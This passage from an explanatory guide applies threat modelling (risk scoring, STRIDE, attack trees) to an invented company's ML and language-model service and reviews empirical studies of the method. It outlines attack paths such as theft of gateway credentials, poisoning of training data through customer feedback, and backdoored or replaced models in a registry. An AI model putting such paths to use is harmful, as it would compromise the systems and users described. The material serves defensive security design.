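These methods can produce far more threats than a team has time to address. Teams usually rank them by multiplying likelihood by impact (R = L × I). Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score both from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means the attack takes major resources and has no public tools, while 5 means almost anyone can carry it out with an automated tool. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

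Corrupting the approved model in S3 has the maximum impact of 5. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give weight poisoning, the corruption of a model's learned numbers, as an example of likelihood 1, so the threat gets a low score of 5. Another analyst might think of an attacker with stolen MLflow credentials and choose a likelihood of 4. That raises the score to 20, which is critical, although customers would hear the same corrupted model in either case. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgment.

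Adding more categories doesn't solve this. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which averages scores from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In their energy case, tampering scored 4.4 and spoofing 4.0. Raising any one of spoofing's five scores by three points would reverse the order. They note that security specialists no longer recommend relying on DREAD alone, because different people give inconsistent scores.

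Multiplication on the five-point scale also underrates rare but severe threats. A threat with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5, so even a catastrophe counts as low. Microsoft argues that in a very large system, a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so multiplying by a tiny likelihood creates false comfort. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood only to shape the response. People can handle rare but severe failures case by case, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

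Microsoft is right that "one in a million" is no reason to dismiss a threat, even well below global scale. If a failure has a probability p in each of N independent conversations, the expected number of failures is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a service with two billion conversations a day will average 2,000 failures a day. If the reference company answers 10,000 questions a day, it will average one failure every 100 days, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 97%.

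The false comfort comes from measuring the risk per conversation, not from the multiplication. Suppose each failure reveals a customer's address and costs the company $20,000. The same risk is then an expected loss of two cents per conversation, which looks trivial, or $73,000 per year (3.65 failures × $20,000), which gives a manager a good reason to act. A team can still multiply if it counts expected failures per year across the whole system.

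Microsoft's rule is better supported when nobody can estimate the likelihood of a failure, or when the company could not survive a single one. Attackers make these estimates especially unreliable, because someone who discovers which question triggers a one-in-a-million failure can ask it repeatedly.

The argument from scale doesn't transfer directly to S3, because more customer conversations don't create more chances to replace the model. If each of 50 deployments a year had a one-in-a-million chance of installing a corrupted model, this would happen on average once in 20,000 years. But the impact grows with the number of customers, since one replaced model would answer all 10,000 questions the next day.

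Ranking by impact alone leaves too many ties. Microsoft's earlier guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), rated attacks by severity, with targeted data poisoning as "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning as "important". In the reference design, stolen MLflow credentials, a dishonest approver and a forged file hash could all put a malicious model into service, so all three would be critical. A team with one week still has to choose among them, and likelihood is the sensible way to break the tie. Attackers have already targeted MLflow credentials, while no known method can forge a modern hash, so the credentials come first.

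## What does a threat map of the reference design look like, step by step?

A threat map is a design drawing with the likely threats, their order of importance and the planned remedies written beside the parts they concern. The six steps below produce one for the reference design. They use STRIDE to find threats, the three hotspot tests to rank parts, and attack paths to catch what a part-by-part search misses. The scores are illustrative because they rest on judgements about an invented company, and another team could justify different ones.

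### Step 1: Divide the design into zones

Before adding boundaries, the team checks that the diagram makes sense. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives some rules of thumb from their work at Microsoft. Every data store needs a writer and a reader. Data must pass through a process on its way in and out, because it can't move directly between a person and a disk.

The four stores pass this check, but the approval status in S3 doesn't. P3 writes models to the registry and P4 reads the approved ones, but nothing in the drawing approves them. The drawing leaves out the staff member who approves models and the web page they use, so step 4 adds both.

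The team then groups parts that deserve a similar degree of trust.

| Zone | Parts | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | X1, X2, X3 | The company doesn't control them |
| Data | P1, S1, S2, S4 | They collect and hold text, much of it from outsiders |
| Experiments | P2 | Staff run code that nobody has reviewed |
| Build | P3, S3 | They produce and keep models |
| Serving | P4, P5, P6 | Customers depend on them directly |

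Nine of the 15 flows cross from one zone to another: F1, F4, F5, F6, F7, F9, F11, F13 and F14.

Another team could reasonably draw the zones differently. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi) maps a healthcare system and puts its model registry in the same zone as the monitoring of models in use. If the reference company moved S3 to the serving zone in the same way, F8 would cross a boundary and F9 no longer would. There would still be nine crossings in total, but P3 would have four instead of three. Any ranking based on crossings therefore depends partly on how the team draws the zones.

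### Step 2: List the questions and shorten the list

STRIDE sets a fixed number of questions for each kind of element.

| Element | Number | Questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Processes | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Stores | 4 | 3, plus 1 for the log in S4 | 13 |
| Flows | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| All | 28 | | 100 |

S3's approval history adds a repudiation question, which makes 101.

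A list of this length is normal even for a small system. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a hobby project that recognises pictures of huskies. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool generated 96 threats for it, many of them repetitive, and the author ended up with nine to test by attacking the system.

The reference company can shorten its list by setting aside the least exposed elements and merging questions that have the same answer.

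| Reason for the cut | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Six flows stay inside one zone | 18 | 83 |
| S1 connects only to P1, in its own zone | 3 | 80 |
| One encryption rule covers tampering and disclosure on the nine crossing flows | 17 | 63 |
| Blocking a flow has the same effect as blocking the part that receives it | 9 | 54 |
| One identity rule covers the spoofing of all six processes | 5 | 49 |
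| One logging rule covers repudiation by all six processes | 5 | 44 |

Three of the remaining 44 are the general rules themselves: encrypt and authenticate every connection that crosses a boundary, give each process its own identity, and log what each identity does. The team can adopt these without much debate. The other 41 each concern a particular part and are worth discussing. Six are about outside parties, 24 about processes and 11 about stores. Discussing them for five minutes each takes about three and a half hours, compared with more than eight for the full list.

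The encryption rule protects data only while it moves between two parts of the system. A document that was already malicious when written still arrives encrypted and intact, so the team considers that threat under the process that opens the document.

Leaving out flows inside a zone is the riskiest cut. Jaal and Bahsi do so because they assume that the parts within a zone can trust each other. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) make the same assumption in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, but the two papers share an author, so they aren't independent support for it. Hernan and colleagues would spend less time on a flow inside a boundary, but they warn that it still carries some risk, for instance if a database is on a different machine from the one the designers had in mind. The team should therefore keep the 18 questions on file and return to them in step 5.

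### Step 3: Rank the parts

The quickest way to rank the parts is to count the boundary-crossing flows that touch each one. P3 and S2 rank highest with three each, followed by P2 and P5 with two each. The gateway and the registry have only one each, although attackers have targeted real gateways and registries.

The three hotspot tests give a different order. The team scores each test from 1 to 3.

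| Score | Input | Execution | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders have no normal way to shape what arrives | Checks, copies or forwards it | Can only pass things to one other part |
| 2 | Outsiders shape it through other parts | Opens complicated files, or lets a model interpret text | Can read confidential data |
| 3 | Outsiders send material directly | Runs code, or loads files that can contain code | Can change something others rely on, or holds keys to other systems |

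The team multiplies the scores because a hotspot needs all three conditions. With addition, a high score on one condition could offset a low score on another. For a store, the execution and reach columns describe the processes that act on its contents.

| Part | Crossings | Input | Execution | Reach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 training pipeline | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| P1 data preparation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
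| P2 notebooks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| P5 inference server | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| S3 model registry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| S1 raw data | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| S2 prepared data and index | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| S4 log and feedback store | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| P4 deployment job | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| P6 gateway | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

P3 stays at the top. The registry rises to joint second because P5 loads files from it, and those files can contain code. S2 falls to the middle because three processes read it, but none should run its contents. P2 gets the highest score for reach because its users can send code to P3, where it runs with P3's permissions.

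These numbers are coarse. If P1 used a dataset loader that can run code, its execution score would rise from 2 to 3 and P1 would tie with P3. The products also aren't proportional to danger, so a product nine times the gateway's doesn't make P3 nine times as dangerous.

The gateway comes last, despite the attacks on LiteLLM, because on the drawing it holds no provider keys and has no administrators.

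In a published example, the threats rated most likely also cluster where data enters the system. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. It rates all six threats for each of 16 elements and marks six of the 96 combinations as highly likely. Five of these concern the source of the camera images or the flow that brings them in, and the sixth is denial of service against one of the processes. No threat to any of the three stores is rated highly likely.

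That may be right for a car, which has to accept whatever its camera captures. But the written analysis doesn't always match the matrix. In the text, the deployed model faces a high risk from manipulated images, while the matrix rates tampering with that process as medium. A team that copies the format should write a sentence of reasoning beside each high or surprising score, so readers can tell which rating to believe when two conflict.

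### Step 4: Add what the drawing leaves out

The reach scores in step 3 are based on the least access each process needs. The team now labels each process with the identity planned for it. Suppose P3 will run under the cloud provider's default identity, which can read every bucket. The team then adds another flow to the drawing, from S4 to P3. P3 already has the maximum score of 27, so its score can't rise to reflect the extra access, and the team has to record it separately.

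The administration pages come next. Suppose the company adds outside model providers and chooses a gateway like LiteLLM. P6 now stores provider keys, and its administrators can add code that the gateway runs. Execution and reach both rise to 3, which raises the gateway's score from 3 to 27. The higher score fits Wiz's view, reported in Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, that companies should protect AI gateways as top-tier assets and stop treating them as developer tools.

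The Hacker News (2026) notes that a gateway takeover also exposes every conversation, and this is true of the simpler gateway in the drawing too. An intruder could read the conversations without any of the service identity's permissions. The reach test covers only permissions, so it scored the gateway too low.

The registry changes too. Jaal and Bahsi drew theirs as a store because registries typically answer requests and don't start connections. All four experts who reviewed their diagram agreed. MLflow is an exception because its webhooks start connections, so a company that chooses MLflow should draw a server in front of S3, with the approver as one of its users. An outsider who can reach the server's web page can then send it requests directly. That raises the input score to 3, and the registry also reaches 27.

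The drawing also omits software and models that other organisations made. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI-specific methods on a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. None found a supply-chain threat. The study's scope made such threats harder to find, because it covered only the processes that use language models and the flows around them. But all three methods also lacked symbols for outside libraries and container images, and an analyst is likely to forget a component that can't be drawn.

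The reference company can keep a list of outside components beside the diagram, with what it assumes about each.

| Component | Assumption | Reason to accept it | Consequence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model from X2 | Nobody planted a backdoor in it | The publisher's reputation and records of its training | The company fine-tunes and serves a backdoored model |
| Libraries and container images in P3 and P5 | Their maintainers meant to release these versions | Matching hashes and a delay before routine updates | Hostile code gets the permissions of P3 or P5 |
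| The cloud's training service | It runs jobs only under the identity the company chose | The provider's documentation and a test job | Training code may be able to read S4 |
| Outside model providers | They keep customers' questions private | A contract and an independent audit | Conversations leak from a system the company can't inspect |

The team can use the last column to decide which assumptions to check. They can confirm the third assumption in an afternoon by running a test job. Nobody can fully confirm the first, so the company needs other protection against a backdoored model, such as limits on what P5 can do.

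### Step 5: Follow two attack paths

So far the team has examined one part at a time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a trial on a power-grid test system in which STRIDE was effective for single components but liable to miss threats that arise only between them. Hernan and colleagues also accept that they can't show that parts which each resist an attack will still resist it once connected.

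An attack tree helps map the threats. It puts the attacker's goal at the top, and the branches below show what has to happen first. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are all required.

#### From the gateway to stored credentials

This path assumes that the company has added provider keys to P6.

1. An outsider becomes an administrator of the gateway through a default key, a flaw that promotes ordinary users, or a stolen staff login.
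2. The outsider copies the provider keys that the gateway stores.
3. The outsider makes the gateway fetch the credentials of its own service identity from the metadata service.
4. If that identity is as narrow as the parts table requires, the credentials can only call P5. If it is a default identity that covers the whole project, they open all four stores.

The outsider needs only one of the three ways in at step 1. Suppose each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Removing the default key lowers it only to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. But the outsider can steal the keys from the gateway only if they are stored there. If the company moves them to a separate key service, none of the three routes lets the outsider copy them from the gateway.

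Nagaraja and Bahsi score a risk using only its most feasible path. This keeps the work manageable, and it is reasonable when one path is much easier than the rest. Here it would give 5% instead of 14%, because it ignores the two other equally easy paths.

#### From a customer's message to the model

A hostile customer can influence the next model without breaking into any system. The table follows the customer's message and uses Intel's terms for the attacker's control.

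| Flow | What happens | Crosses a boundary? | Attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| F11 | The customer sends a message | Yes | Arbitrary changes to that message |
| F12 | The gateway passes it to P5 | No | The same |
| F14 | P5 saves it in S4 | Yes | Contributes to the log |
| F15 | P1 collects it as feedback | No | Contributes to P1's input |
| F3 | P1 turns it into a training example | No | Contributes to the training data |
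| F5 | P3 trains on it | Yes | Influences the model |
| F8 | P3 saves the model in S3 | No | The same |
| F9 | P4 fetches the approved model | Yes | The same |
| F10 | P4 puts it into service | No | Influences answers to everyone |

Five of these nine flows cross no boundary, so step 2 set them aside. The most important is F15, where a stranger's text becomes training data. The later boundary crossings offer little protection because each is expected behavior. P5 is supposed to write to S4, P3 is supposed to read S2, and P4 is supposed to fetch approved models. This path is a reason to share the caution of Hernan and colleagues rather than assume that a flow inside a zone is safe.

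In the healthcare system that Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed, poisoning through retraining requires three things: access to the training data or pipeline, active retraining, and weak filtering. Here, the customer gets access through the feedback loop, the company retrains regularly, and P1 has no check yet. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood of model tampering at only 2 or 3 out of 5 because they assume that the attacker must break into the infrastructure or work there. A customer of the reference company needs to do neither, so the team shouldn't copy that score. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the same point about retraining pipelines in general. The customer would still have to get enough poisoned examples through.

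The husky project marked the same threat as not applicable because its system doesn't learn from users' pictures. That decision was right, but it would become wrong if someone added a feedback loop. A team should therefore write the reason beside every threat it dismisses.

Intel's case study of a retrieval system suggests a simple fix for the drawing. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide that system into four zones: source documents, data processing, the language model with its filters, and monitoring. If the reference company also gives S4 its own zone, F15 becomes the tenth flow to cross a boundary, and the usual method no longer skips it.

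The case study also breaks an attack into conditions that must all be met. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safety rules, requires the attacker to write a suitable question, get it past the filters and receive the unfiltered reply. The researchers judged the filter to be the weak point and focused their remedies on it. They cover the gateway in less detail, listing only the danger that someone manipulates requests after bypassing the login. Stored credentials don't appear among the weaknesses they found. The case study doesn't rank its findings, so a team would need something like step 3 to decide what to fix first.

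### Step 6: Turn the findings into requirements

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that threats without remedies make "a list nobody can act on". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues heard much the same from seven developers at the company they studied, who wanted templates, clear ownership and a connection to the ticketing system they already used. The developers had read a report on the three methods but hadn't applied them, so their answers show what they expected to need.

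For the reference company, the main findings become six requirements. Each has one owner and a test that can fail.

| Finding | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in at P6 exposes provider keys | A separate service holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests | Gateway engineer | Store a marked dummy key and search the running gateway for it |
| Strangers can reach P6's administration page | Only staff can connect to it, and P6 won't start without a strong key | Gateway engineer | Try to connect from outside, then try to start P6 without a key |
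| Someone with S3's credentials can replace a model | Only staff, P3 and P4 can connect to S3, and P4 rejects models without a signature that S3 can't create | Deployment engineer | Try to connect from outside, then change one byte of an approved test model and ask P4 to install it |
| P3 loads public models directly | An import job loads them first and passes on only safetensors files | Head of model training | Import a harmless file that tries to read S2 |
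| Customers' words reach the training data through F15 | P1 reads only ratings from S4, and staff write the new examples | Head of data | Send a unique phrase as a customer, run the next data release and search for it |
| An approver can deny approving a model | S3 sends approval records to a log that approvers can't edit | Security engineer | Approve a test model, then ask a colleague to prove who did it |

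The last test resembles one from the husky project, whose author planned to alter the stored model and see whether anyone could prove who did it.

A requirement doesn't have to remove the original weakness. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that defenders can break an attack at another link in the chain if that is cheaper. The signature check does this for the registry, whichever flaw the attacker used to get in.

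Zhang and colleagues show how a measurable target makes a security requirement easier to check. Their policy for approving models requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance when testers alter its input images by a specified amount, so an engineer can test whether a model passes. One of their ten security controls instead calls for "robust input validation mechanisms", and a team could argue at length about whether it has them. They also had the engineers who would build the controls check whether each one was feasible, which helps an owner avoid inheriting a requirement that nobody can meet.

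The reference company revises its design once to meet all six requirements, then scores it again. The revision adds the key service, the import job and a holding store for imported models.

| Part | On the drawing | With missing details added | After the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 data preparation | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| P2 notebooks | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| P3 training pipeline | 27 | 27 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
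| S3 model registry | 18 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| P5 inference server | 18 | 18 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| S1 raw data | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| S2 prepared data and index | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Holding store (new) | – | – | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| P6 gateway | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 |
| Import job (new) | – | – | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
| S4 log and feedback store | 12 | 12 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |
| P4 deployment job | 6 | 6 | 6 |
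| Key service (new) | – | – | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |

The gateway's score falls the most, but only to 9, because an intruder there could still read and alter conversations. The scores for the registry and the inference server fall because P5 now loads files that can't contain code. P3 no longer receives models straight from the public hub, but it still runs notebook code.

P1, P2 and P3 are now tied for first, so the next revision should start with them. The company could split P1 into smaller jobs, or give notebook code a training pipeline that can't write to the registry.

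The feedback change shows why the team shouldn't rely on the scores alone. It closes an entire route from the public to the model, yet it lowers only S4's score, from 12 to 6. A manager who funded remedies by how many points they remove would rank it well below the gateway work.

The revision also adds two processes and a store, which bring 15 more STRIDE questions, not counting those for the flows between them. The key service needs particular care because it now holds every provider key. The team should answer the new questions before it approves the revised design.

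## How well does mapping threats before implementation work?

The reference company's threat map ends in six requirements, but it doesn't show how many threats the team missed. Researchers can measure that only on a system whose threats they have already listed. Most such studies asked students to analyse ordinary software. The results suggest that teams report many real threats but also miss a large share.

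### What student teams find with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen followed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The teams had 7.5 hours of lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two of the researchers decided which entries in a published STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then checked the teams' reports against those entries. On average, a team found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong.

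The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably find more. Teams took an average of 33 minutes to find each correct threat, and writing the threats up roughly doubled the time.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access rules. They drew much larger diagrams and worked more slowly, but the shares of correct and missed threats hardly changed.

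*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 110 students in 27 teams. The teams analysed a home-monitoring system with sensors, a gateway and a cloud service. Some applied STRIDE to one element at a time, and the rest applied it to interactions, meaning connected parts and the data that passes between them.

| | Newspaper, years 1–2 | Newspaper, year 3 | Home monitoring, by element | Home monitoring, by interaction |
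|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| Existing threats that teams found | 36% | 31% | 62% | 49% |

The two experiments used different systems and different versions of STRIDE, so the higher speed in the home-monitoring study doesn't show that students had improved. Within that study, the only statistically significant difference in the table is in the last row, where working by element did better. The 60% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the average numbers of correct and wrong threats in the same paper imply about 50% and 44%.

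*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students. It again found no significant difference in speed or in the share of correct threats, although this time the teams working by interaction did slightly better. This evidence gives a company little reason to prefer either variant.

A team analysing a diagram can learn more from the errors themselves. Tuma and Scandariato's students did best on flows that crossed a trust boundary, and reported more false threats to processes and stores. To describe a realistic attack on a store inside the system, an analyst has to explain how the attacker gets past its access controls. Analysts face the same difficulty with the model registry, S3. In the newspaper study, teams missed almost three denial-of-service threats for each one they found, and about half of the repudiation threats they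 reported were wrong.

In the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues looked for threats that teams repeatedly overlooked and found none. This suggests that a second team working separately would help find threats the first missed. If two teams each find 36% of the threats and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.64², or 59%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some threats are harder for everyone to find.

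These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. In the newspaper study, a threat counted as missed only if it was in the STRIDE catalogue, so overlooking a threat outside the catalogue would not have affected a team's result. In the reference design, poisoning through customer feedback could be such a threat.

Finding threats also changed the requirements students wrote. In the third year, the four teams wrote login and access requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed some form of login existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and protection for credentials in transit. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same system twice.

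### Do professionals do better?

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first study the assets and then follow scenarios through the diagram. They recruited 15 people at two automotive organisations, where two teams analysed the same system with different methods. Teams using either method found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. This supports following attack paths as well as searching part by part. Security expertise had only a small effect on quality, which makes the student results somewhat easier to apply to companies, although 15 people are too few to settle the matter.

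The best-known field study is *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018), which introduced threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, the city's main digital defence organisation. The 120-day study included an hour of training, individual sessions and a follow-up after 30 days. At the follow-up, Stevens and colleagues report, 20 of the 25 were still using threat modelling in their daily work. According to TechBeacon, in the first four months the organisation blocked 541 additional intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts and found three server vulnerabilities.

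These are practical benefits that a classroom experiment can't show. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and nobody knows how many of the 541 attempts would have succeeded. The staff were also defending an organisation that was already running, so the study provides little evidence about mapping threats before implementation.

None of these studies set out to test threat modelling on AI systems. Few studies have examined how organisations apply the technique in practice, according to *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024).

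### Tests on AI systems

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats to a system based on a diagram of it. The user draws the diagram from a set of 72 AI-related symbols, such as one for training data. The tool looks up each symbol in threat catalogues from MITRE, OWASP and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the user picks the threats that apply.

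For the test, four experts first analysed a healthcare platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it, and found 44 threats. Seven people without security knowledge then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Those four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who knew little about AI. The paper's conclusion that participants "effectively identified all potential threats" is too generous, because three of the seven did not.

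The task was also easier than it sounds, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. Participants had to recognise the right threats rather than think of them. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats each person selected, though they acknowledge that users still have to discard some. No group did the same task with a plain checklist. Scores for ease of use ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100.

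ThreatFinderAI can also estimate losses, but a worked example gives a reason to check its arithmetic. A law firm considering a language model estimated that it might lose customers in up to five incidents over ten years, at up to 500,000 Swiss francs each. The tool's "pessimistic" result, meant to have a 20% chance of being exceeded, was 2.67 million francs. But the firm's upper limits multiply to only 2.5 million, and it was 90% confident in its estimates, so the chance of losses above 2.67 million should be lower than 20%.

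Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to a pedestrian detector and then tested four defences. Without an attack, the defences raised the detector's miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4%. Under an attack that combined poisoned training labels with altered camera images, they lowered the miss rate from 46.2% to 17.6%. The defences also increased processing time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that the defences work on one detector, but it doesn't show that the threat analysis was accurate. No second team chose defences without a threat map for comparison. In some cases, two of the four defences did as well as the full set, or better. An engineer who knew the standard attacks on image models might have chosen those two without a threat map.

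### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a list of threats in minutes. Grofsky (2025) tested this with AegisShield, a tool that gives an OpenAI model a description of a system, recent vulnerability records and reports of current attacks. The model writes three threats for each STRIDE category. Grofsky ran the tool 30 times on each of 15 published case studies and compared the resulting 8,100 threats with 243 written by human experts.

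A program scored how similar in meaning each expert threat was to each generated threat in the same category, where 1 is identical. The average was 0.51, and 1,594 of the 21,870 pairs, about 7%, reached the study's threshold of 0.7. The share of expert threats that the model reproduced could be higher than 7%, because even a perfect set of generated threats would produce many pairs that don't match. If an expert lists three different ways to tamper with a system and the model writes the same three, only three of the nine pairs should match.

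Grofsky's main test has the opposite problem. It counted a run as successful if at least one pair reached 0.7, so a run could pass by matching one expert threat and missing all the others. In 14 of the 15 case studies, significantly more than half the runs passed. A better measure would check whether the run contained a good match for each expert threat. That would give the share of threats missed, the figure on which the student teams did worst.

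Similar wording also doesn't make a threat correct, and the study includes no expert count of how many generated threats were false for the system in question. AegisShield links threats to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, and 93 of the 8,100 threats came with identifiers that don't exist. A program can catch these by looking them up, but a plausible threat to a connection that the system doesn't have is harder to catch. Such threats are more likely because the model has to write a fixed number per category, so it writes three repudiation threats even if only one applies.

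Some of the answers may also have been in the model's training data, because most of the case studies came from published journals or conferences. Grofsky writes that the tool had no prior exposure to the experts' threats, but also that OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. A fairer test would use private designs.

Cost is the strongest argument for using a language model. Grofsky estimates that a threat model costs about $3.60 when GPT-4o writes it and $600 to $3,000 when an architect does, based on eight to 40 hours of work at $75 an hour. One run of AegisShield took less than ten minutes. Someone still has to check the output, which takes an hour and a half for 18 threats at five minutes each. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are a poor guide to the quality of a current one.

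For the reference company, a sensible approach is for the team to list threats itself first and then ask an AI model what is missing. If the team reads the model's list first, it may stop looking for threats once it has responded to every suggestion.

### When the system no longer matches the drawing

The main objection to mapping threats in advance is that the system a company runs differs from the one it designed. An engineer opens a port to fix a problem and forgets to close it, or a data scientist starts using the logs for training. Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture* that threat models made at the design stage go out of date as teams add features and update software. Many incidents also begin with a detail too small to appear in any design diagram, such as the example master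 key that still worked on hundreds of LiteLLM gateways.

Defenders of early mapping can reply that how much damage such a mistake causes depends on the design. An example key left on the reference company's gateway, P6, does far less damage if a separate service holds the provider keys and P6's identity can only call P5.

This reply is right, but it depends on the company having built what it drew. A narrow identity on the diagram protects nothing if someone has since given P6 a broader one, so the company needs a way to compare the diagram with the running system.

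Pecka and colleagues automate part of that comparison by drawing the diagram from the system itself:

1. Their program reads the configuration to find the components, the zones they belong to and the rules on who may connect to what.
2. It records which components actually exchange data.
3. It combines the two in a diagram and flags any connection that the rules don't allow.
4. It turns zones into trust boundaries, applies STRIDE and other threat catalogues, and looks for attack paths that cross several boundaries.

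They tested the program on a small software-production system with eight components, including an MLflow registry, a store of training data and an inference server. They installed the system on their own virtual machines, on a Kubernetes cluster and on AWS, and planted the same 17 types of threat each time. Seven of these types involved machine learning, such as a registry without a login or a build server that could overwrite training data. They then compared their program with six scanners run at default settings.

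| Tool | General threats found (of 10) | Machine-learning threats found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pecka and colleagues' program | 10 | 7 |
| Kubescape | 8 | 0 |
| Prowler | 8 | 0 |
| Docker Bench Security | 7 | 0 |
| Checkov | 3 | 0 |
| Trivy | 1 | 0 |
| KubeLinter | 1 | 0 |

The program found nine more types of threat than the best scanner, but Pecka and colleagues chose the threats, planted them and built the program. Its perfect score therefore shows only that it can detect threats they had in mind. They report no false-alarm rate, and they accept that custom rules could let the scanners find four of the seven machine-learning threats.

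Pecka and colleagues say that static tools can't detect five of the 17 threats because detecting them requires observing network traffic, but in their own results scanners detected two of the five. In the AWS version, the threat to the training data was a permission that let the build server write to the storage bucket. A person can read that permission in the configuration, or in a table like the one for the reference design, before any data moves. Observing traffic is more useful for checking whether a connection is used and for finding connections missing from the diagram.

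Even then, the program detects only traffic that occurs while it is recording. It recorded traffic on the virtual machines for three minutes, and the researchers ran every workflow beforehand so that each connection would appear. In the reference design, F15 carries feedback to data preparation only when the company collects examples for retraining, perhaps once a month. A three-minute recording on an ordinary day would miss it, so the company should record during a full retraining cycle.

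Pecka and colleagues didn't compare their program with a threat map made at the design stage, so their experiment doesn't show that early mapping fails, or how many of the 17 threats it would have prevented. For example, a team that wrote "the registry requires a login" as a requirement might never have installed a registry without a login.

### What a convincing study would compare

A convincing study would randomly assign teams to several unpublished cloud AI designs. Some teams would use no set method, some would use STRIDE, and others would add a catalogue of machine-learning attacks or a language model. Another group should be a language model working alone. Every group would need the same time limit, because a method that finds twice as many threats in four times the hours may not be worth using.

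The list of real threats must come from people who don't know which method each team used. It should combine expert reviews with attacks on a working version of each design, so that it isn't limited to the threat catalogue that one of the methods uses. Researchers should count missed and false threats separately. They should also report severe threats on their own, because a team that finds 20 minor threats but overlooks write access to the model registry hasn't done well.

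This would take more people than any of the experiments so far. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation between teams and δ is the smallest difference the study should detect. The formula assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In the newspaper study, the share of threats found had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With that spread, researchers would need about 25 teams per group to detect a difference of 20 points. If each team had four people, comparing two methods would take about 200 participants.

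Counting threats would not show whether the finished system is safer. To find out, researchers would have to build each design twice, once as first drawn and once with changes based on the threat map. Testers would attack both versions and record what they could read or change after each break-in. The researchers should also plant the same everyday mistakes in both, such as a default key or an open port, to test whether the revised design limits the damage.

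The study should then follow the systems through at least six months of normal changes. At the end, researchers would compare the permissions and connections in use with the original drawings, and repeat the attacks. They would then know how much protection had survived, and whether regular checks like those of Pecka and colleagues had helped preserve it.
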